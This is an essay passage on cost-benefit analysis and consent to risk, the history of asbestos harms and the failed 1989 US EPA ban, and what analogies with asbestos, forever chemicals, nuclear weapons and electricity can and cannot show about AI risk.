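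Weights still don't resolve the basic objection. With two million customers instead of one million, the translation service passes again even at η = 1, although each translator loses as much as before. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, distinguishes between comparing one person's harm with another's benefit and cancelling the harm. Even if we are sure that the benefit is larger, the person harmed is no better off. Compensation does more than weights because the translators actually receive it.

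### Risk without consent

Most people see a difference between a climber who risks her own life and a factory owner who risks the neighbours' lives. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, make no moral distinction between the two. Using the value of a statistical life can also obscure the difference. Hansson describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed arsenic in drinking water with values taken from the extra pay that male workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers had accepted risk in return for pay, unlike people who drink tap water.

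Hansson suggests that it may be right to pay more to protect people from risks they cannot avoid. An analyst could, for example, count each death from such a risk double. In the invented case of a model with $200 billion in benefits and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, this would raise the expected loss only from $1 billion to $2 billion. Each death would have to count 200 times as much for the expected loss to equal the benefits.

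A right not to face risk without consent would block the release, but it would also stop people from driving or lighting a stove. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in a 2012 survey (abstract on PhilArchive). *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two solutions. Rights theorists could say that a risk violates rights only above some threshold, or they could allow infringements but require compensation for all of them. Both solutions have practical problems, and the article concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the rights view unless someone can justify a threshold.

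Thresholds for individual risk also work badly for large disasters. If a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening would kill a million people, who could be anyone on Earth, each person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 80 million, which any workable threshold would allow. If it would kill everyone, each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. A rule about individual risk does not account for everyone dying together. The consent objection is therefore strongest for concentrated harms, such as exhaust from a data centre's own generators.

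Collective decisions might stand in for individual consent. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that communities should help design, govern and oversee AI rather than just consume it. A town that votes for a data centre does not have the consent of the residents who voted against it. But the vote would take the decision away from the people who profit, whose role in it is much of what Bjarnason objects to.

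### Rights as limits

Some harms seem wrong even when they produce more benefit than harm overall. Steven Kelman's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) describes a police chief who cannot catch thieves and frames an innocent man. Nobody finds out, and the punishment deters enough crime to prevent more suffering than it causes. Kelman expects readers to find this wrong and concludes that an act can be wrong even if its benefits exceed its harms. By the same reasoning, a company cannot justify selling software for making nude pictures of classmates by showing that buyers enjoy it more than the victims suffer.

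Kelman does not treat most rights as absolute. He says that when rights conflict, people must deliberate and consider, among other things, the duty to promote happiness. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, replies that such deliberation needs numbers. Cleaning a city's air might let one asthmatic stay in town but put 1,000 people out of work, or it might let 1,000 asthmatics stay but put one person out of work. Asking only whether clean air matters more than work does not distinguish the two cases.

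DeLong is right about pollution, where the question is usually how much to allow, but his reply does little to resolve the case of the framed man. In the same set of replies, the economist Robert Solow grants that ethical or political principles may override whatever a cost-benefit analysis can capture. Rights therefore still limit what an analyst may weigh, at least for grave wrongs done to particular people. They give less guidance on small risks spread over many people.

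### Goods without a common measure

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Kelman thinks incommensurability is a good reason not to put dollar values on things that nobody buys or sells. Hansson answers that the problem would remain without dollar values, because governments would still have to compare deaths with diseases and both with the loss of a species.

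The reply shows that we cannot avoid comparing harms and benefits, but money can still be a poor measure of them. Nyborg says that cost-benefit analysis measures total net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less", and rich people can pay more. Kelman points out that the measure can also be circular. Suppose residents would demand $80 million to accept a noisy data centre but could pay only $30 million to be rid of one, and the site is worth $50 million to its owner. The data centre won't be built if the residents start with a right to quiet, but it will stay if the owner starts with a right to make noise. The analyst cannot use these figures to decide who should have the right, because the figures depend on who already has it.

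Hansson adds that analysts tend to leave out effects they can describe only in words, such as social isolation or a poorer culture. This favours whichever option has drawbacks that are harder to measure. Defenders such as Bruce Yandle reply that they offer the analysis only as an aid to decisions. That is a fair answer as long as officials also consider what the total omits.

### The victims of refusal

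Refusing AI also harms people. Gans (2024) argues that there is already important evidence of substantial benefits from AI, while some of the feared harms may never occur. Blocking a useful system leaves the people it would have helped worse off, and they did not consent to that either.

Suppose doctors screening 100,000 women would miss 200 fatal cancers. An AI system would catch 100 of these but miss 10 that the doctors would have found. Ten women would die because of the change, and 100 would be saved. But nobody knows before the screening who the ten are, and if the risk is spread evenly, each woman's chance of a missed fatal cancer falls from 0.20% to 0.11%, so every woman has reason to agree to the change. That may not hold if the system does worse on some group of women, since their risk could rise while the average falls.

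Refusing to calculate can also lead to deaths, as the economists Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito argued in their reply to Kelman. If one safety programme saves a life for $20 million and another for $1 million, moving $20 million from the first to the second saves 20 people instead of one.

Both examples are strongest when the people at risk share in the benefit. When they don't, the obvious remedy is compensation. Endörfer sees required compensation as a compromise for harmful but highly beneficial activities, since banning them would be extremely costly. Compensation works fairly well for lost income, although a graduate may never be able to prove that she lost a job because of AI, but it works badly for death. In the invented case, the developer could in theory pay everyone on Earth 12.5 cents for a 1-in-80-million risk of dying, or $1 billion in total. After a disaster,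 no payment could compensate the million people killed. A developer that kept the whole $200 billion and paid nobody would still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

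## How asbestos harms were recognised and why action came late

Doctors, inspectors and manufacturers learned that asbestos kills by piecing together scattered evidence over several decades. Asbestos is a group of mineral fibres that resist heat and fire. Mining of the most common kind, white asbestos or chrysotile, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but the British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* opens with this hundred-year gap.

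### The first warnings and the first rules

The inspector was Lucy Deane, one of the first women in the job. She reported that doctors had traced injuries in workers' lungs to the dust, and that under a microscope its particles were jagged like glass. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history of the case for the same agency, shows that she also knew convincing proof would require comparing death rates among workers with those of other people, which she had neither the time nor the opportunity to do.

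Nobody else did it for about thirty years. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now made considerable efforts to control the dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and no official checked whether the other nine had died. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They needed less proof, presumably because they would have had to pay if the suspicion proved right.

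In 1930 the medical inspector E. R. A. Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price published the first health study of asbestos workers. Of the 363 people they examined, a quarter had asbestosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, but 66% of those with twenty years or more did, which was strong evidence that the dust was the cause. The true rate was probably higher, since the study left out people who had quit because they were ill.

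Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, medical checks and compensation. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, which excluded people who installed or removed asbestos. Inspectors brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

From the mid-1930s, doctors in several countries described asbestos workers with lung cancer. Germany made lung cancer in asbestos workers a compensable disease in 1943. But individual cases could not show how much asbestos raised the risk, since some workers would have developed lung cancer anyway.

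In 1953 Turner Brothers, an asbestos manufacturer in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He compared them with the number expected in the general population and found that people with at least twenty years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Doll published the result in 1955, but Britain did not compensate asbestos workers with lung cancer for another thirty years, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

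Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer harder to prove. A later American study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than 50. A company could blame a worker's death on smoking even when he would probably have lived without the asbestos.

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is normally so rare that researchers could start with the patients and look for a shared cause. In South Africa, a local doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases near the asbestos mines and sent samples to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They toured the district, asking families and colleagues where each patient had lived and worked. Of 47 patients, all but two had come into contact with asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. Their paper appeared in 1960. A few months of exposure seemed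 enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and lung cancer usually took ten years or more.

In a mining district, many healthy people had breathed the dust too, which left room for doubt. Evidence from London helped to answer it. Gee and Greenberg recount that Newhouse and Thompson traced 76 mesothelioma cases in one hospital's records from 1917 to 1964. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did. Of the others, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

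Irving Selikoff, a doctor in the United States, wanted to study factory workers, but the company refused him its records. He instead used trade union lists to study insulation workers, who handled the finished product. Of 392 who had at least twenty years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. He presented these results in 1964. By then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Selikoff had shown that workers who used asbestos products, whom the British rules left out, were at even greater risk than the people in the factories.

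### How latency hid the harm

Lung cancer from asbestos typically appears 20 to 25 years after the first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. This delay, called latency, made nearly every reassuring argument about asbestos impossible to refute at the time.

Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1950. Workers who die of lung cancer in 1960 breathed most of their dust before the change, so the owner can attribute their deaths to the earlier conditions. Evidence about the effects of the reduced dust level emerges in about 1975. By then the factory has probably cut its dust again, and the owner can repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna" and trace it from Murray's remark in 1906 to a 1965 study of Doll's Rochdale workers, which suggested that the special danger to life might have been completely eliminated.

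Short studies were misleading for the same reason. In Selikoff's group, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. A study that stopped after ten years could have found no clear excess, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for evidence of safety.

Healthy old workers were also reassuring. In 1952 the Turner Brothers company doctor visited the Canadian mines and reported that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous. In the 1980s, British workers told Gee about the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party. Neither observation included the workers who had died, a mistake Deane had already warned about in 1898.

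### Ignorance, concealment and the case for asbestos

Some of the delay came from ignorance. Nobody in 1906 could have known about mesothelioma, and the 1931 rules dealt with asbestosis because that was the disease Merewether and Price had studied. But officials could have surveyed workers' health and dust levels before 1910, and the ignorance of the next two decades was partly due to their failure to do so.

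The Turner Brothers directors had Doll's findings before the public did and tried to stop him publishing them. Two American studies that found extra respiratory cancers in mice reached the industry but remained unpublished. Much of this concealment came out only when victims sued and their lawyers obtained internal papers. *Climate change*, an opinion article from the British Safety Council, accuses the companies in general of suppressing adverse research, but the case against Turner Brothers is more specific and stronger. Concealment can't explain the whole delay, because Doll's paper was in print from 1955 and Britain did not ban all asbestos for another four decades.

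By the 1960s, many people knew asbestos was dangerous and still thought it worth using. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, called the idea of a complete ban "ludicrous". Gee and Greenberg report that it argued asbestos was often impossible to replace and could save more lives than it put at risk. One estimate from 1919 put deaths in theatre fires worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s at 2,216, and claimed that asbestos could have prevented 95% of them, or about 105 a year. Asbestos had other benefits, such as insulating boilers and lining brakes, but by the mid-1990s it was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone.

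*The Lancet* also compared asbestos with having nothing in its place. An analyst should compare it with the next best material. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s. They spread slowly, partly because asbestos cartels worked against them and partly because asbestos was cheap, since workers, families, health services and building owners bore most of the cost of the damage. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while some widows of its workers received £1 a week.

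After 1964, newspapers, television programmes, unions and victims' relatives kept pressing for action. Britain updated its rules in 1969, but the new dust limit did not account for cancer. The researcher Julian Peto later estimated that one in ten workers exposed to dust at that level would develop asbestosis. Further limits followed in the 1980s. France banned all forms of asbestos in 1997, Britain adopted its ban in 1998, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same.

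### The American ban and the figures in dispute

The United States tried to ban asbestos before any of these. Its workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had been lowering the permitted level of asbestos dust since 1971, but OSHA (1983) concluded that workers under the limit then in force still faced a "grave danger" of incurable cancer and asbestosis. OSHA also could not protect people exposed outside work, such as those who changed their own brakes at home. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could protect them under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", provided that it chose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately.

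The EPA took ten years and compiled a record of over 45,000 pages before issuing its final rule, *Asbestos* (1989). The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, starting with flooring and roofing felt in 1990 and ending with pipes, shingles and replacement brakes in 1996. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that switching to other materials would cost consumers about $460 million over 13 years.

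Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban. According to the opinion, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. Dividing the cost by 148 gives $3.0 million to $5.4 million per life. American agencies today value a statistical life at about $10 million, or a little under $4 million in 1989 prices, and by that standard the benefits of the whole ban roughly equalled its costs.

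The average covers very different products:

| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263m | $6–8m |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5m | $7–8m |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181m | $14–54m |
| Pipe | about 3 | $128–227m | $43–76m |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34m | $72–106m |

These five groups account for $408 million to $710 million of the total, which leaves about $40 million to $90 million for brakes and everything else. Brakes and similar products accounted for over 100 of the lives saved, so banning them probably cost less than $1 million per life. An analyst who took the figures at face value would have banned asbestos in brakes and allowed it in pipes.

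The court nevertheless overturned the ban on brakes too. Smith thought the agency had done its most impressive work there, but it had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop as well with other linings. An engineering report the agency had commissioned did not settle this, and one of the engineers testified that extra road deaths would outweigh any gain in health. The agency had also declined to estimate how many cancers the substitutes would cause. In separate proceedings, it had estimated that factories making PVC, the likeliest replacement for asbestos pipe, caused up to 20 deaths a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because most PVC does not go into pipes that replace asbestos, but the agency expected the pipe ban to save three lives in 13 years, so it needed to check whether the substitute would cause more deaths than that.

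Smith also disputed how the agency discounted future deaths. It used a rate of 3% a year but treated each death as if it happened in the year of exposure. He wanted the discounting to be based on when the injury occurred, which would have made a mesothelioma death 40 years after exposure count as only 0.31 of an immediate death. The long latency that had hidden the harm from doctors would therefore also have reduced its weight in the calculation.

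He also objected that the agency ended its count at the year 2000 and treated all lives saved later as an "unquantified" benefit, which it then used to defend the most expensive bans. A longer period would have helped the agency less than it might seem. According to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, the agency's estimates covered the cancers from 13 years of exposure, so counting more years of sales would have added costs as well as lives saved. The clearest omission was later exposure to products already sold, such as when a repair crew in 2020 cuts open a pipe installed in 1995.

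Above all, the agency had compared only two options, a total ban and no new rule. Smith read the Act as requiring the agency to show that warning labels, tighter workplace limits and other milder measures would not be enough. The manufacturers claimed that better controls could cut workers' exposure from brakes by up to 90%. The agency replied in part that employers would not obey such controls, but Smith held that the agency had to assume reasonable enforcement. Given that Britain had brought only two prosecutions in 37 years, the agency's view seems to me more realistic.

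A few paper and felt products and all new uses of asbestos stayed banned, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. The agency did not try again to use that section of the Act to ban a chemical already on the market until Congress changed the law.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis sank the ban

Rothschild (2023) argues in *Unreasonable Risk* that the EPA could have justified its asbestos ban on cost-benefit grounds with the information it already had. Drawing on archival documents, she blames the ban's failure on a long dispute with the White House budget office over whether the EPA or OSHA should deal with asbestos, and on the EPA's refusal to put numbers on all the harms. Many officials and campaigners had instead concluded that no ban could pass a cost-benefit test if the asbestos ban had failed one.

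That is easier to believe for brakes than for pipes. To bring the cost of the pipe ban down from $43 million to $4 million per life saved, the agency would have had to show that the ban would save about eleven times as many lives as it had estimated. Better estimates would still not have met the court's demand for a study of milder measures. The ban failed partly because of what the agency left out and partly because the law put such a heavy burden of proof on it.

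Congress amended the Act in 2016. The agency may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though it still considers them when choosing what to do about that risk. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. In return for the change on costs, Democrats accepted wider limits on states' power to make their own rules. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because any other method of deciding also needs estimates of exposure and harm, which the agency still often lacks.

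The new law led to another ban in March 2024. It covers specified uses of chrysotile, including the diaphragms that some chemical plants use to make chlorine (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Bans Ongoing Uses of Chrysotile Asbestos*, 2024). Chrysotile is the only form of asbestos known to be still in use in or imported into the United States (Field, *5th Circ. Denies EPA Asbestos Rule Challenges Over Standing*, 2026). The rule does not ban the other types or remove the old asbestos in buildings.

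Chemical industry associations challenged the rule as too strict, and unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges for lack of standing, because no challenger had properly shown an injury that would entitle it to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The rule remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026). In September another panel of the same court had struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) compares the possible effect of that decision to the upheaval of 1991.

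### What the delay cost

Rothschild cites an estimate, based on 2019 data on workplace exposure, that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, about as many as guns or car accidents. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 projection of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

The 202 lives in the EPA's calculation look few beside such figures, mainly because the agency was counting what a ban could still achieve in 1989. By then, most of the people who would die had already breathed the dust, so the delay had removed most of the benefit of acting.

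A 1999 Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders (€18.6 billion) in building and compensation costs. That is roughly three-fifths of the victims and costs expected between 1969 and 2030. The study was done for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues, so the figures deserve some caution.

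They still allow a rough test of whether a cost-benefit analyst in 1965 should have favoured a ban. Gee and Greenberg say that transport studies commonly value a life at €1 million. Counting every victim as a death puts the avoided harm at about €53 billion, or about €16 billion after discounting at 3% for 40 years. A Dutch ban would have been worthwhile unless replacing asbestos cost more than that, which seems unlikely given how many substitutes already existed. Nobody in 1965 could have known the number of victims so precisely, but Doll, Wagner and Selikoff had published enough to show that it might be very large, and the €16 billion figure leaves plenty of room for error.

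A cost-benefit analysis that used reasonable estimates and compared asbestos with its substitutes would thus probably have led to an earlier ban. It was harder to settle who had to prove what while those estimates were uncertain. When Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, the judges did not require France to quantify the risk, and they let it rely on respected scientists even if they held a minority view. The judges upheld the ban in 2001, partly because nobody had shown that careful handling would protect workers well enough. The EPA, by contrast, lost the American case partly because it had not shown that careful handling would fail.

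Under the French approach, a government will sometimes ban a product that later proves safe, and Gee and Greenberg accept that drawback. The American approach leaves people exposed until there is proof of harm, which takes about 40 years for mesothelioma and could take as long for any AI harms that are slow to appear.

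## What comparisons with past technologies can show

The history of asbestos is a guide to AI only if AI shares the features that made asbestos so harmful for so long. Other people compare AI with forever chemicals, nuclear weapons, electricity or the internet, and the comparison they choose usually matches the policy they favor. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that people who liken AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control, while those who liken it to electricity want innovation to proceed freely.

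### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from respects in which two things are alike and concludes that they are probably alike in a further one. Such conclusions never follow with certainty, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), but the support for them can be strong or weak. Applied to asbestos, the argument runs like this:

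1. Asbestos was cheap, useful and widespread before anyone knew its long-term effects, and it did great harm.
2. AI is cheap, useful and widespread, and nobody knows its long-term effects.
3. AI will therefore probably do great harm.

This reasoning would rule out penicillin, as would Bjarnason's substitution of "asbestos" for "AI". In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton calls this simple form of argument "bare analogy" and notes that people have long known it permits too many conclusions. The argument also needs a reason to think the shared features cause the harm. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped the modern study of analogy, required this too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in her account the parts of the two things must correspond, and causal relations must connect the parts within each.

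Hesse discussed the analogy between sound and light, in which echoes correspond to reflections and pitch to colour. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that both travel as waves and that sound needs a material such as air to travel through, so they inferred that light must need one too, which they called the ether. They were wrong, because reflection and colour depend on light being a wave, and not all waves need a material to travel through.

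A difference between AI and a past technology matters to a comparison only if it affects the cause of the outcome being compared. AI is software and asbestos is a mineral, so AI can't scar lungs as asbestos does, but that difference doesn't affect whether a manufacturer hides bad results.

An analogy may help researchers decide what to investigate even if it proves nothing. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and only predictive analogies have to be correct about causes.

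### Machine learning as asbestos

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, told a medical conference that machine learning, the technique by which most modern AI learns from data, is like asbestos (Berkman Klein Center, *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, 2019). He said it is "all over the place, even though at no point did you explicitly install it". A hospital might never decide to buy AI, for instance, and still receive it in an update to its records software. Zittrain added that machine learning may have latent bad effects that people regret only when it is too hard to remove.

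"Latent" can mean undiscovered or delayed, and Zittrain's later examples are of undiscovered faults. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he cited MIT students who changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, after which Google's software identified it as guacamole with 100% certainty. He also cited gender and skin-type biases in commercial face-recognition programs. Researchers found these faults by testing the software. Mesothelioma was a delayed harm that no examination in the first years of exposure could have found. More testing before release helps with undiscovered faults, but finding delayed harm requires following users for years.

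The writer Cory Doctorow uses the asbestos image for a different argument. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), he says that executives admire AI for producing far more code than a programmer can, but that code is a liability and only what it does is an asset. Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* quotes his claim that AI cannot do people's jobs, though salesmen can persuade their bosses that it can. But asbestos did its job well, which is why builders kept using it. As AI improves, Doctorow's argument becomes weaker and Zittrain's becomes stronger, because people install more of a tool that works.

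| | Asbestos | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Latency** | About 20 to 40 years for the cancers | None for fraud or a wrong answer; perhaps years for lost skills or lost trust |
| **Spread before testing** | Over 100 products decades before the first health study | Developers test models before release, but mainly for faults that show quickly |
| **Cost of removal** | High, because workers must strip buildings without releasing fibres | Low for a model on the supplier's own computers; high once copies circulate or staff have lost the skills it replaced |
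| **Concealment by producers** | Proven in court papers | Companies hold much of the evidence, though some publicise dangers in their own models |
| **Available substitutes** | Mineral wool from the 1940s, and others for most uses by the 1970s | People or older software for many tasks, usually slower or dearer |
| **Passive or active hazard** | Passive: fibres harm people who breathe them | Passive in a scoring program; active in an agent that chooses its own next steps |

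The comparison with asbestos supports the claim that AI could do slow, diffuse social harm, because the two cases share some causes. Asbestos makers profited at once, while the damage came decades later to people who often could not trace it to one product. The fall in junior hiring could work the same way, since any shortage of experienced workers would come years after the savings, and nobody could show which firm was responsible. But asbestos killed so many people because of what its fibres do inside the body, so we can't use its death toll to estimate how much damage a shortage of trained staff would do.

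The comparison also supports the claim that dependence can make a faulty technology hard to give up. Suppose a hospital employs 20 radiologists, buys a program that reads scans, and gradually cuts the number of radiologists to 8. Ten years later, researchers discover that the program misses one type of tumour. The supplier can withdraw it the same afternoon, but training a radiologist takes about ten years from the start of medical school. The hospital would probably keep using the program despite knowing about the fault, much as owners leave asbestos in their walls because removing it is expensive and dangerous.

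The history of asbestos is not evidence for or against the claim that people might suddenly lose control of advanced AI. Asbestos has no goals, makes no plans and does nothing to avoid removal, so its history can't show how an agent behaves. Evidence about that danger has to come from AI systems themselves.

### Forever chemicals and the choice of method

Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds that persist in water and blood. Manufacturers have used them in raincoats and food packaging. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

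So far this repeats the asbestos story, but the comparison adds a long dispute over how to measure harm from small doses. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 1,000 units and that people take in 1 unit. If risk rises in proportion to dose, a person's risk is 0.01%, which means 10,000 cancers among 100 million people. If doses below 10 units are harmless, there will be no cancers. In the 1970s, American agencies produced very different estimates from identical studies because they made different assumptions of this kind, and both industry and campaigners sued.

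AI testers face a similar choice when they estimate how often real conversations are hostile. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of hostile test questions. If one real conversation in 10,000 is hostile, a billion conversations will produce about 2,000 dangerous answers. If hostile conversations are a hundred times rarer, they will produce about 20. A developer that wants to release the model has a motive to choose the lower rate, and outsiders can't easily check it.

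The National Research Council's 1983 report, known as the Red Book, recommended estimating a risk separately from deciding how much risk to accept. This separation makes disagreements clearer but doesn't end them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the straight-line assumption for radiation, which the commission had reaffirmed in 2021. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the order cited no supporting evidence. A government can therefore change a risk estimate without having new data or saying that it now accepts more deaths.

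The consumer advocate Ralph Nader distrusted cost-benefit analysis because officials can always ask for a more precise number before acting on harm that people already see. His objection applies to AI too. A biased hiring program is fairly easy to study today, and officials can deal with it without first settling how to test the most advanced models.

The comparison with chemicals is weaker where regulators need to measure something stable, because a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is, while a chemical stays the same from year to year. Restricting a system that writes text also raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not.

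### Nuclear technology

People who fear a catastrophe usually compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their main reasons for the comparison are that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale.

Experts disagree about whether AI, like nuclear weapons, could cause a catastrophe. After the discovery of fission in 1938, physicists could work out from theory that a bomb was possible, and the bombing of Hiroshima then removed any doubt about its effects. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Nuclear history can't show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, though it may suggest what to do if it is.

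Nuclear policy is also hard to copy directly. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some researchers would control advanced computer chips instead, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them may do little once somebody has released a trained model. Makrehchi adds that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, so treaties may come too slowly.

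Hatz argues that the analogy still has several uses despite these differences. One is to warn against policies that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would probably look just as unfair to its rivals. Another use is to make radical proposals easier to discuss, because the Baruch Plan shows that governments have seriously considered one before.

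Nuclear strategy also provides concepts for analysing competition. Stafford and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, combined the logic of arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This is a conceptual use in Pietsch's sense, and it can be valuable even if AI resembles nuclear weapons in few other ways. But there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to find out whether particular policies prevented a war or luck did.

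### Electricity and the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything while remaining under human control. Makrehchi extends the comparison to personal computers and mobile phones. Each of these technologies automated some task and made it available to many more people, while a few companies kept control of production. This pattern supports predictions about AI's ordinary effects, such as cheaper routine drafting, reorganised jobs and a handful of dominant suppliers, because AI systems are also expensive to build and cheap to use.

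The historical record offers much less reassurance about extreme outcomes. Makrehchi observes that no technology in history has escaped all governance, and that societies adapted even to the Black Death and nuclear weapons by building new institutions. But historians can only study dangers that humanity survived, so they would find no human extinction in the record whether the past risk was tiny or considerable. Comparisons with electricity are also limited because AI can help design its successors.

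Makrehchi therefore suggests watching AI directly for signs that it is departing from the familiar pattern, such as systems that improve their own training without human oversight or harms that grow faster than audits can reduce them.

### Late warnings and false alarms

Choosing examples by their outcome can make almost any attitude to new technology look wise. The European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings" reports mostly cover hazards that governments ignored for too long. A reader who knows only those cases will conclude that early warnings are nearly always right, while someone who collects past panics about harmless inventions will conclude the opposite. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones, but such cases are hard to find. If a regulator wrongly rejects a safe drug, nobody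 takes it, so nobody learns how many patients it would have saved.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a risk that was not real, then checked each against scientific reviews by international bodies or, where there were none, by national agencies and journals. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

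| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Governments took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked other harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| **False alarm** | **4** | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, damage to the ozone layer, and asbestos in schools. Critics had put all of them on lists of exaggerated scares, so a long list of supposed panics is poor evidence that people worry too much. (Teflon, a product of the PFAS industry, is among the undecided cases.)

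Hansen and Tickner also call the fear of false alarms misplaced, but their figures don't establish this. The 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to publish, many of them from the same few books, so the 4 false alarms among them don't show what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict either way, 4 (one in eight) were false alarms.

The definition also keeps the number low, because scientists can rarely be highly confident that something is harmless. At the time, the world's main cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in humans. Rules that are far too strict for a real risk don't count either, so the table would list the American ban on asbestos shingles as a response to a real risk, despite its high cost per life saved. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

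A false alarm is not always a bad decision, either. In early 1976, twelve soldiers in New Jersey caught a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December.

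Including lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $220 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3% to 6%, and many experts thought the chance was higher than that. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials rejected this because distribution would take too long.

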